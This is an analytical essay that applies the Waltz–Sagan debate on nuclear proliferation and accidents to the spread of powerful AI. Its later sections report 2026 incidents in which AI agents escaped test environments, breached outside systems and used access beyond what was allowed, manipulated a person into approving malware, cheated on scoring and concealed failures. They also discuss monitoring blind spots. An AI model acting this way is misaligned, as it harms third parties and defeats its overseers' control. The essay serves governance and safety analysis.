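American false alarms have tested the first barrier far more than the later ones. From 1977 to 1983, according to Barrett and colleagues, there were 999 Missile Display Conferences and six Threat Assessment Conferences, and none of these alarms is known to have reached a Missile Attack Conference. The first barrier therefore stopped more than 99 per cent of false alarms, which is good evidence that a designed safeguard worked. But the next barrier faced only six alarms. Even a barrier that let through one alarm in three would have about a 9 per cent chance of stopping all six. The 999 alarms give optimists some support, but they are very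 weak evidence of how officers or presidents behave when an alarm gets past the first check.

It is harder to tell luck from a working safeguard when a person, rather than a switch, prevented an accident. The Chatham House report treats disobedience as evidence of luck, because the safeguards would have failed if everyone had followed the rules. An optimist can reply that governments put people in the chain of command so that they can use their judgement. That reply is fair if the officer's job was to decide whether a warning was credible, but weaker if he ignored orders to pass the warning on. Whether his decision was luck depends on whether most people with his training would have done the same.

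The historical facts may also be too uncertain for any such judgement. Baum and colleagues cite an account of the Soviet submarine near Cuba in which Vasili Arkhipov helped to calm the captain, who never came close to firing his nuclear torpedo. In that case several barriers to firing may have remained, whereas if Arkhipov did overrule a decision to fire, his refusal was the last one.

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that neglecting luck is dangerous because people who are overconfident that they can control nuclear weapons take less care. He also challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce the fear that makes leaders cautious. His challenge applies to Waltz's claim that fear led Kennedy and Khrushchev to end the Cuban missile crisis quickly. If some leaders are not afraid, or become afraid too late, fear will not restrain them when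 it is needed.

In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), Pelopidas adds that research on nuclear weapons suffers from survivability bias because scholars draw their lessons from a history in which catastrophe did not happen. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about large nuclear wars. If one had killed most of humanity, few people would be left to study the record, so our clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. This argument has much less force for a single accidental explosion, such as one that destroyed an air base, because plenty of historians would have survived to write about it.

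Secrecy is a bigger problem for the study of accidents, since it hides many close calls. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, thinks a fuller list could help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk. It would certainly give a lower bound on the number of close calls, but to estimate the risk of an explosion, we would still have to judge how close each one came.

### Who has to be right

The joke on Arms Control Wonk that Sagan has to be right only once describes a real asymmetry. An optimist who advises that nuclear weapons can safely spread needs to be right about every state that gets them, for as long as it has them. For her to be 95 per cent sure that nine states will avoid accidental use for fifty years, the average chance per state would have to be below about one in 9,000 a year. By the rule of three, nine states would need about 2,900 years without accidental use to establish this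 from a clean record alone.

Nobody could meet such a standard, so the optimist has to rely on reasons, such as how a state designs and stores its weapons. She can also say, as Waltz did, that some risk is worth accepting because deterrence prevents wars. Knopf accepts that this is the right kind of argument, but points out that it turns the dispute into one about how much nuclear risk to tolerate in return for fewer conventional wars.

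He also quotes Peter Feaver's remark that a theory of deterrence that correctly predicted peace 99.5 per cent of the time would belong in the "social science hall of fame". Such a theory could still be a poor guide to policy. Feaver did not say what period or set of cases he had in mind, but if the remaining 0.5 per cent were each state's yearly chance of failure, nine states would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one failure in fifty years.

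Knopf suggests that we need not choose between the two theories, because Waltz's may explain how states behave most of the time and Sagan's may explain the exceptions. This seems right for accidents. If leaders are usually careful with nuclear weapons and their organizations occasionally fail, we should expect long periods without an accidental detonation, which is what we have seen.

The asymmetry does not make Sagan's theory true. He sets no deadline, so no finite number of years without an accident could refute him. A single accident would not prove everything he claims, either. If an accidental nuclear explosion happened in Pakistan tomorrow, he would be right that such accidents happen even when the owner wants to avoid them. But the later nuclear states account for 145 of the 505 state-years, so even if they were exactly as safe per year as the first five, there would have been a 29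 per cent chance that the first such accident would happen in one of them. One explosion there would be a poor basis for concluding that new nuclear states are less safe than old ones.

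## Whether established nuclear states can make new arsenals safer

If another state builds the bomb, the experienced nuclear states will have to decide whether to help it look after its weapons long before there is enough evidence from accidents to settle the dispute. An optimist who trusts new nuclear states to be careful has little reason to object to such help or to think it urgent. A pessimist should want it more, but Sagan, himself a pessimist, is wary of it because he fears it could persuade new states to run the kind of forces that have accidents.

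### The case for sharing

The United States learned much of what it knows about nuclear safety from its own accidents. It could tell a new nuclear state that an aircraft breaking up may pull out a bomb's safing pins, as happened at Goldsboro, so that the state need not learn this from an accident of its own. Such advice would be especially useful to an opaque program, which cannot test its designs and has few outside critics. The United States would benefit too, because an accident might start a war that drew it in.

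Forms of help differ in what the donor has to learn about the weapons and in how they might affect readiness.

| Form of help | Danger it addresses | What the donor must learn | Possible effect on readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | Unauthorized use | How the weapon arms, if the donor builds the lock | Leaders may send complete weapons to the field sooner |
| Safer warhead design | Accidental detonation | Details of the warhead | Crews may keep weapons assembled |
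| Storage security | Theft and sabotage | The layout of the site, if the donor installs the equipment | Little |
| Personnel screening | Unauthorized use and theft | Little | Little |

None of these would help a president whose radar wrongly shows six incoming missiles. Better warning systems might help, but a government that trusts its radar may also plan to fire as soon as the radar shows an attack. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, the Pentagon official John Foster suggested in 1973 that the United States might share warning information with France to give it the option of launching on warning.

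### Sagan's objections

Sagan thinks the United States may want to share information with new nuclear states about storage security, safer designs and personnel screening, provided that this does not make their weapons readier to use. He is doubtful about how much of this sharing will happen and about what a broader program would encourage.

He expects American officials to worry that helping a new nuclear state would signal that they do not really oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. He was writing about help in protecting forces from attack, but the worry applies equally to help with locks. It is most serious when other states are still deciding whether to build a bomb. Once a state has had a bomb for years, safety advice adds little to the signals it already receives. In 2008, for example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, exempted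 India from some of its guidelines, which was a much clearer sign of acceptance than advice on screening guards.

Sagan also expects the recipients' leaders, and especially their officers, to be reluctant to discuss sensitive matters in detail for fear of exposing vulnerabilities and organizational weaknesses. This follows from his argument about blame, since an officer who hides a near miss from his own commander is unlikely to describe it to a foreign one. He similarly thinks that American efforts to promote civilian control of the military will work best where they are least needed.

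His most important objection is that safety measures could make leaders overconfident. If they came to believe they could safely run a large arsenal on high alert, help with safety would be "highly counterproductive". Suppose a state assembles its weapons only during a two-week crisis once a decade. Its leaders then receive foreign locks and safer warheads, and feel safe enough to keep the weapons assembled all the time. The weapons would spend about 260 times as long in their most dangerous condition. If every day carried the same risk, the new equipment would have to cut the daily risk by a factor of 260 to leave the state no worse off. Days of crisis are more dangerous than ordinary ones, so the real factor would be smaller, but it could still be large.

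The United States did something like this when it trusted the safety mechanisms in its sealed-pit bombs and flew them on airborne alert. But a leader who fears a surprise attack may put weapons on alert with or without good locks, and in that case the locks can only help. Sagan's objection is strongest where fear of accidents keeps the weapons in storage.

### What Article I permits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limits the help that established nuclear states can legally give new ones. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so only the first five nuclear powers qualify. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are therefore non-nuclear-weapon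 states under the treaty, even though they have nuclear weapons.

On a narrow reading, Article I forbids only help in making or acquiring nuclear weapons. Pakistan already has them, and a fence around a depot does not help it build another. A stricter reader would stress "in any way" and "encourage". An engineer can hardly explain how to make a warhead one-point safe without explaining how the explosive compresses the core, which would also help a state design its next warhead. The strict reading is persuasive for warhead design but much less so for fences or screening. Coded locks fall between these cases, because explaining how a lock works reveals little about the weapon, but fitting one requires knowing how the weapon arms.

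In 2002 Congress made it American policy to encourage and, where appropriate, work with India and Pakistan to protect their nuclear devices from theft, unauthorized use and "accidental employment". Congress required any help to be consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and specified that it would not amount to recognizing either country as a nuclear-weapon state. Other American laws restricted aid more tightly. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* concluded that feasible help would probably focus on nuclear material and jobs for personnel, with little for the weapons themselves.

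### Telling the Soviet Union about coded locks

The United States first tried to make another country's arsenal safer by sharing an idea with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. In December 1962, six months after Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links (PALs) for American weapons in Europe, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. Moscow could do so without admitting that it had a problem, letting anyone inspect a warhead, or revealing where its weapons were.

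The Soviet Union later used coded locks, but there is no good public evidence of how much the American disclosure influenced that decision. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to distrust officers with nuclear weapons and might have built locks anyway. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the contacts over PALs as a precedent for work on AI. It concludes that earlier exchanges between specialists can be critical to later cooperation, which is a weaker claim than that the contacts prevented an accident.

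### Secret help for France

In 1989 Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, revealed in the magazine Foreign Policy that the United States had secretly helped France with its nuclear forces. He had interviewed more than a hundred former officials. Both governments confirmed there had been help, though the American government insisted it was lawful. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989), the French added that their forces did not depend on foreign technology.

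Ullman dated the start of the program to 1973, but Burr (2011), in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, used declassified American documents to date it to 1970–71. The French had asked for help with their missiles in December 1969, and in 1971 President Nixon approved "minimal" aid covering nuclear safety, computer exports and making existing French missiles more reliable. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, so Article I's ban on assisting non-nuclear-weapon states did not apply to it. The main legal obstacle was the American Atomic Energy Act, which restricted sharing weapon designs.

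The safety talks with France began in June 1972. American officials could explain the principles of PALs but not the details. They were willing to talk partly because they hoped to learn more about the French arsenal, which is what Sagan thinks recipients of safety help fear. The United States also kept the British informed, although it had agreed with France that neither would tell third parties.

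Ullman's most sensational claim was that the Americans gave the French "negative guidance". French scientists would describe what they were doing or planning, and the Americans would tell them whether they were on the right track, without handing over a design. The documents partly confirm this. In the summer of 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for such guidance on the trigger of a warhead, which has more to do with building a better weapon than a safer one. In 1975 a senior American official told the French that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle. The Wilson Center page does not establish when the Americans began to give this guidance, and some of Ullman's own interviewees doubted that anyone knew what the scientists had told each other over lunch.

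Nobody can show that the talks made French weapons safer. State Department officials came away thinking that the French were already cautious about safety, and French law keeps the relevant archives closed. The effect on missiles is better documented, because the French said the American advice had saved them "time and money". The program helped France ensure that its missiles would always work, but its contribution to the "never" side of the always/never dilemma is unknown. By 1975 President Ford had authorized aid to make French missiles less vulnerable, along with information on missiles that carry several warheads. Although this aid was not meant to prevent use on false warning, some of it may have reduced that danger, because a state with vulnerable missiles is more likely to fire them early.

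### What Pakistan accepted and refused

The United States reportedly offered Pakistan help with nuclear security soon after the September 2001 attacks. The Stimson Center puts the money appropriated from 2001 to 2007 at more than $100 million. According to the Center for American Progress, a research institute in Washington, the equipment allegedly included intrusion detectors, identification systems, fencing, helicopters and night-vision goggles.

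Pakistan kept the Americans away from the weapons. Its officials insisted on the right to "pick and choose" and said they would accept only "non-intrusive" measures. They denied rumours that the United States had supplied PALs, and retired officers have said that Pakistan developed its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) quotes General Khalid Kidwai, who long ran the Strategic Plans Division, as saying that a country able to build nuclear weapons and missiles would find PALs "a far simpler technology". This is Waltz's argument about trained experts. It may well be true of the lock itself, but it does not establish whether Pakistan has fitted locks to every weapon or who holds the codes.

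Pakistan had good reason for its caution. In late 2001 its leaders were unsure whether the United States would bomb their nuclear sites if they refused to help against the Taliban. President Pervez Musharraf reportedly had the weapons moved to at least six new secret locations. In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, about to become secretary of state, told senators that Washington was prepared to try to deal with the weapons if radicals seized power. The United States was thus offering to guard weapons that it might also try to capture or destroy. With a foreign-made lock, Pakistan would also have had to worry about a hidden way to disable the weapon.

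American officials later praised Pakistani security. One former official wrote in 2014 that terrorists were very unlikely to obtain a weapon or nuclear material there, and he credited measures by Pakistan's own government and military. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former head of intelligence at the Department of Energy, called the American aid "money well spent" while admitting there was little transparency about how Pakistan spent it. The equipment plausibly made theft harder, but its effect on the risk of accidental use is much less clear, partly because Pakistan probably already stored its weapons in parts by 2001.

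A thief may find it easier to carry off a core than a complete weapon, so guards and detectors matter more when a state stores its bombs in pieces. Aid that supplies such equipment is therefore a sensible complement to low alert.

Sagan's fear about overconfidence is hard to test in Pakistan's case. Pakistan expanded its arsenal after the aid began, and in 2011 it tested the Nasr, a missile whose warheads would be hard to control near a battlefield. But Pakistani officials explain the Nasr as a response to Indian plans for a rapid invasion, and no public evidence suggests that American aid influenced their decision. American advice also did not stop Pakistan from developing the missile.

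### Securing weapons after the Soviet collapse

The largest effort began in 1991, when Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, usually called Nunn-Lugar after the senators behind it. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and guards and scientists were going unpaid. The United States paid for secure rail cars, storage containers, a plutonium store and bullet-proof blankets to protect warheads. It started with window bars, fences and blast-proof doors, and later added cameras and sensors. When American officials found that guards were leaving their posts to gather firewood, they gave the guards blankets.

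Help is more likely to have reduced the danger in this case than in any of the others. The Stimson Center credits the program with eliminating more than 7,000 warheads. If they had the American accident rate of 1966–80, about one serious accident per 100,000 warhead-years, eliminating them would prevent roughly one accident every 14 years. However, Soviet accident rates are unknown, and Russia had already agreed to deep cuts under START I, so it might have retired many of the warheads anyway, though more slowly. Critics also argued that the aid freed Russian money for other military spending.

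Most of the warheads belonged to Russia, an established nuclear state. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan became independent with Soviet weapons on their soil and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. For these three states, the help mostly meant removing the weapons, which is a different policy from teaching a new nuclear state to keep an arsenal safely.

### When a recipient can afford to accept

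Supporters of the Nunn-Lugar program believed it should improve physical security without improving anyone's ability to use the weapons. The program could easily keep to this limit because its work on storage and transport dealt with weapons leaving service. Russia also revealed few new secrets by accepting help, since START I had already required each side to declare its missiles and bases. In addition, Russia did not expect an American first strike.

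The Congressional Research Service pointed out that India and Pakistan are in a different position. Gathering their weapons at a few well-guarded sites would help protect them from theft, but it would also make them easier for an enemy to destroy in one attack. Rumours of such an attack circulate in Pakistan in almost every crisis. Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $50 million of the program's money outside the former Soviet Union, but the only such spending by January 2005 was $20 million on chemical weapons in Albania.

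Help is therefore most likely to lower risk when it does not make the weapons readier to fire or require the recipient to reveal where they are. Screening methods, accident histories, the principle of the coded lock, and detectors that the recipient's own engineers can install all meet both conditions. Aid for missile reliability does not, because it makes the weapons readier to fire. Help with warhead design is doubtful even if the recipient reveals no locations, because leaders may be more willing to keep safer warheads assembled.

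Even modest exchanges depend on political relations. The United States and China opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. Specialists from both countries met there in July 2026, but by then rivalry had derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), a non-governmental organization that works on nuclear security.

A donor that respects the recipient's secrets gives up the chance to see whether its help worked. The United States, for example, cannot easily check whether Pakistan is using the detectors it sent.

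## What the dispute implies for the spread of powerful AI

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and others are catching up. Governments that think these systems are dangerous have to decide how much it matters who has them, which is close to the question Waltz and Sagan argued over. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, covering early attempts to control the bomb, rivalry between great powers, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The dispute about accidental nuclear use can add more specific lessons, because both sides relied on premises about the owners of a dangerous technology, and we can check whether each one holds for AI companies.

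### Proposals to keep powerful AI from spreading

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows openly from nuclear strategy. As Hatz describes it, the plan relies partly on a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would refrain from trying to dominate others through AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. The plan would also keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by controlling advanced chips, blocking misuse, and guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

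The deterrence in this plan resembles Waltz's, but it is also vulnerable to false warning, since a government might mistake a rival's ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and attack it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that a similar arrangement would stay stable, because it works only while countries can monitor and disrupt one another's projects. They rate its risk of war as high.

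Barnett and Scher also compare a lightly regulated industry with a single American national project. They expect light regulation to let companies race and dangerous capabilities spread, while a national project would limit the spread but start an arms race between countries. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation and low under a national project, but the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both. These ratings are judgements by researchers who favour a third course, an internationally agreed halt. Even so, they separate misuse from accidents, which discussions of nonproliferation tend to conflate. Restricting AI to a few developers may keep it from terrorists without preventing accidents by those developers.

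Critics doubt that governments could restrict the spread of powerful AI at all. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. Second, nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can withhold, and AI needs no equivalent material. Third, even a primitive nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of an AI system depends on how good it is.

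Advanced chips are the AI input most like uranium, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones with machines from a single Dutch supplier. But Horowitz and Kahn point to large-scale smuggling of chips into China, and expect Chinese firms to learn to make their own. They think export controls can give a country some time but won't stop the spread. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technologies that many states already have.

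Their case against the nuclear model is persuasive on export controls but mostly doesn't affect Sagan's argument, which explains how organizations hide mistakes, confuse responsibility and pursue the wrong goals. Those problems don't depend on nuclear material. Hatz defends the analogy in a similar way, finding that most of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. It is also useful to learn that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

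Hatz's review also describes the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A rule that trusted today's leading AI companies and distrusted newcomers would invite the same reaction, along with the charge of a double standard that Gusterson made about nuclear weapons. After what happened at the leading companies in 2026, the rule would also be hard to defend on their safety record.

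### What happened at the leading developers in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' skill at computer security using agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. The test environment should have kept them off the open internet. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, which draws on OpenAI's own report and an investigation by the AI research nonprofit METR, roughly 700 agents took part. They turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, coordinated with one another and looked for ways around the restrictions. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and ran code on 41 of its production server workers, which nobody at OpenAI had ordered them to do.

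OpenAI later told more than 100 outside organizations that its models might have bypassed their security, disrupted their online services or otherwise affected their websites. Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged that their models had entered real systems without authorization during research or testing. In July, Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations. An outside testing firm had mistakenly given Meta's model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems.

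Google, Meta and Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments that were left connected to the internet. This resembles the Indian air force's account of its BrahMos launch. In both cases, people seem to have treated a live system as a drill. OpenAI's case was different because its agents worked around the restrictions.

Another incident shows how hard it can be to stop an AI system once it has started. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. The company said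 its newer models were less likely to behave this way.

An accident with an AI agent can also be a case of unauthorized use, because the agent can take unauthorized steps itself. The product at OpenAI did so, whereas the colonel's missile had no part in his decision. An AI developer therefore needs safeguards against its own system as well as its staff.

All four companies are established developers, which counts against the idea that inexperience alone causes accidents. But they also had some of the most capable models, tested them heavily, and were well placed to detect and report problems. The American list of nuclear accidents has the same bias. In August a public tally listed seven incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta, according to StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*. We can't say that Meta was more careful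 without knowing how many tests each company ran.

AI companies are also less experienced than their age suggests, because they release new models every few months and their staff have little time to learn how each one behaves. New equipment often caused trouble in the American nuclear program.

### What is known about later entrants

There is no comparable body of evidence on the companies that came later. The public cases are few, and most are poorly documented.

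The best-documented case involves Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose benchmark results rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reported in August 2026 that the model had got out of a test environment designed by the AI Security Institute. It did not try to breach other companies' websites. Frontier Security, the American firm that ran the test, said the model lacked guardrails against hacking. StartupCafe reports that the environment was badly configured and blocked some kinds of web traffic but left programming tools that offered a way around the block. The result therefore depended on how people set up the test as well as on the model.

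*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts that ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, neither of which its task authorized. In October 2026 the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that more than a dozen agents running on the cloud service of Tencent, another Chinese company, had made about 2,800 attempts in eleven days to get into Alibaba's mapping service. The agents found ways around the service's defences, though researchers saw no sign that they reached closed systems. The researchers could not tell whose model the agents used.

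The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports, citing research documents and experts, that agents running on Chinese models have learned to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure, much as American ones have. This suggests that later entrants have the same kinds of problems as the leaders, but it doesn't show whether they have them more often, which is where Waltz and Sagan disagree. A later entrant may have no reported breaches because it is careful or because it hasn't looked for them.

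### Does the developer pay for its accidents?

Waltz expected states to guard their weapons because a careless state could suffer retaliation. AI companies don't face that kind of retaliation. When OpenAI's agents escaped and harmed Hugging Face, nobody threatened to destroy OpenAI in return.

The company did suffer some consequences. It halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its researchers' safety concerns, and Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* records that it announced a pause the day after disclosing that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. Customers may also avoid a developer whose agents break into other people's computers. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident did $500 billion of damage and the company responsible was worth $50 billion, nine-tenths of the cost would fall on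 others. A company's incentive to take care is therefore weakest for the largest accidents, which are the ones a nuclear state that fears retaliation has most reason to avoid.

Liability law could shift more of the cost back. Hatz notes that some writers look to the rules for nuclear power, which often make the plant's operator liable, limit how much it must pay and require insurance or a government guarantee. The limit would matter a good deal for AI, because once a company's liability reaches it, the company has no further financial reason to prevent a worse accident.

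Liability also depends on knowing whose system did the damage. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents had made crude attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June 2026. The attempts resembled earlier activity that the lab had traced to OpenAI, but it could not confidently attribute them to the company. Waltz imagined Libya being blamed for someone else's attack, but with AI the more common error may be that a developer escapes blame for what its agents did.

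Better records of what agents do would help. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes promises about an agent's behaviour, such as which computers it may contact, that others could check against a log. If ROME had opened its connection with a tool that recorded the destination, this check could have exposed it. If the agent opened the connection by typing a command directly, the log would have missed it, and an insurer could not have included it when setting a price.

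### Does building a system prove the ability to control it?

Waltz thought that a state able to build nuclear weapons would have people able to look after them. This inference is weaker for AI. A bomb designer has to understand fairly well how the bomb explodes, but AI developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well on a large number of tasks, and they can do this without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Barnett and Scher say the field has little or no understanding of how these systems work.

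Events in 2026 support their doubts. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that a group of models were using a message board they had set up to share notes on how to cheat. OpenAI conceded that warning signs before the July breach could have prompted an earlier response. The company had built both the agents and the test, and it employed some of the field's leading specialists.

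Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin thought the scoring was probably one of the reasons for the agents' behaviour. The Romanian outlet Financiarul, relaying Fortune in *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, describes the analysis he wrote with two co-authors. An agent that could not answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so cheating carried no extra penalty and might succeed.

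A base commander who attends only to his readiness figure is in much the same position. AI training can create this problem on a much larger scale, because developers run tens of thousands of exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set up and monitor them. People can watch the scores rise without seeing what bad habits the model has learned.

Sagan's point about backups also applies to AI monitoring. If a company trains a monitoring model in a similar way to the model it checks, both may have the same blind spot, just as NORAD's telephone lines shared a relay station.

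Waltz's premise has some value here. OpenAI did eventually find the message board, and Anthropic reviewed its own incidents and changed its training. A company without skilled researchers might have done neither. But the developers' skill in building their systems did not give them control from the start, and Sandia's engineers needed decades to fix the faults they found in American bombs.

### Do late entrants have few, simple systems?

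Seng's argument for small arsenals applies least well to AI. Each additional warhead takes scarce material and years of work, but a company with one trained model can run hundreds of agents on it within hours, limited mainly by how many chips it can rent.

Late entrants can start with advanced AI systems. Kimi K3, for example, was close to the level of the leading models when it appeared. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) expected the spread of models that are smaller, easier to hide and cheaper to train. He cites an estimate that language models double in efficiency about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's performance in two years with about a seventh of the computing power. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and Kembery warns that progress may level off.

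Cheap models aren't necessarily dangerous. North Korea's first crude bomb could have destroyed part of a city, but a model two years behind the leaders may be able to do little that defenders haven't already prepared for. Horowitz and Kahn's point about graduated value helps the optimists here. The danger from a late entrant's model should depend on how close it is to the most capable systems and how much access its users give it, and a country that limited both could have many small developers without much risk. Kembery worries that small models could still acquire dangerous abilities while staying below the computing-power thresholds regulators use to decide which models to inspect.

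### Does secrecy hide faults?

AI companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, and their incidents tend to become public in the same ways as nuclear ones. An agent that breaks into another company leaves traces on a computer its developer doesn't control. OpenAI's agents left messages on public wiki pages that somebody later had to clean up. An agent that evades its restrictions without touching anyone else's systems may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

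Disclosure has also been slow. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and the company disclosed this nearly twelve weeks later, on 9 October. The attempts on the Canadian website became public four months after they began, and only because Transluce had investigated.

Still, outsiders have learned far more about AI accidents in a few months than about Pakistani or Israeli nuclear accidents in decades. AI developers have published reviews that embarrassed them. Independent groups can also test any model that the public can use, whereas nobody outside Israel can test whether an Israeli warhead would survive a fire.

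Secrecy can also keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it. Hatz reports that researchers disagree about how well this works. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He inferred that AI secrets would leak too, so the leader in AI development would have little time for safety work if it had put that work off until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy also damages deliberation inside an organization and trust between rivals. Their argument fits Sagan's, because people who can't discuss a project openly are less likely to hear what is wrong with it. A sensible compromise is to guard a model's weights closely but publish reports of incidents.

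### Does competition shorten the time for checks?

A nuclear state hurries because it fears losing its weapons within minutes. AI companies compete over months, so a developer that finds a fault usually has time to stop and think, but it is under pressure not to because stopping could lose it customers and investment. Financiarul describes an industry in which safety checks compete with release dates.

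OpenAI's decision to halt a release shows that a leading company can put safety ahead of its schedule. But OpenAI had been under public scrutiny for more than two months, and a company with no recent scandal might have found the decision harder. By contrast, the American air force kept up airborne alert long after the Goldsboro crash.

More entrants could increase the pressure, depending on how close they are to the leaders. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. A leader that is two years ahead can spend three months on tests and remain ahead, but one that is two months ahead would lose first place. Ten distant followers may therefore add less pressure than one near-equal rival, much as the risk of false warning depended more on hostile pairs than on the number of nuclear states.

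In the same model, investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A company that trusts its monitoring, for example, may give its agents access it would otherwise have withheld. Sagan objected to helping new nuclear states with safety for the same reason.

### Can developers share safety methods without adding capability?

A developer can share some AI safety measures with any rival without making the rival's model more capable, just as the United States could tell the Soviet Union about coded locks in 1962 without helping it build better missiles. For example, OpenAI's agents misused a package store they needed for downloading software. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that a list of approved destinations would have missed this, because the store was on the list. A rule allowing agents only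 to read from the store could have caught them.

Safety methods that change the model are harder to share without also sharing capability. If a company learns how to stop its agents from cheating on tasks, those agents become more useful to customers, so sharing the method with a rival also improves the rival's product. American advice to France had the same problem. Companies will be less willing to share a safety method the more it improves the model.

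Sharing safety technology also requires trust. Hatz reports a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with Russia and China. Simple ideas were fairly easy to share, but complex technology required close cooperation in which each side risked exposing sensitive information. Ding applied this finding to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI", which would limit who can use a powerful model. A rival might adopt the idea of such a lock but refuse to let an American install one, as Pakistan reportedly did with its nuclear weapons.

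AI developers can share accident reports more easily than nuclear states can, because a report on a badly configured test doesn't reveal where missiles are kept. Hatz cites work proposing that developers agree in advance on which events they must report, as the aviation and nuclear power industries do. This would help with the problem of blame that Sagan describes, since an engineer who follows a reporting rule doesn't have to decide alone whether to embarrass the company.

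### Models that anyone can copy, in constant use

Stealing a nuclear warhead leaves the total number unchanged, and the owner can discover the loss by counting. A thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can make any number of further copies. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3, which anyone can download, alter and run.

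In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) considers this speed of spread the main difference between AI and nuclear technology, and thinks arms control treaties may be too slow to keep up. Waltz took comfort in how hard it is for new owners to build a bomb, but someone can download a finished AI model without showing any comparable ability. They can also remove any restrictions the developer trained into it, whereas a thief who steals a locked warhead still has to defeat the lock.

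Faults spread in the same way. If a model has a hidden tendency to cheat under pressure, every copy has it. A developer can correct the version it runs on its own computers for customers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. But thousands of outside users may find a fault that the developer missed, and critics can inspect a published model, which they have never been able to do with a warhead.

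The other large difference is that AI models are in constant use. A warhead may sit in a vault for thirty years and never be used, so keeping it on low alert can remove most of the chances for an accident. A developer earns nothing from an AI model in storage. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and one task in a hundred million ends in a harmful action that nobody authorized. The company should expect such an action every ten days on average, even though each task is extremely safe. A developer could therefore adopt the equivalent of Seng's best remedy, keeping the weapons in pieces, only by giving up most of the benefits of its model.

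However, frequent use makes learning easier. AI companies constantly see small failures and can measure whether a change reduces them, much as aircraft carrier crews can. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) used research on organizations like these carriers, along with normal accident theory, to assess AI systems. Only eight of the 92 reported AI incidents they counted involved some malice, so there were already many accidents to study.

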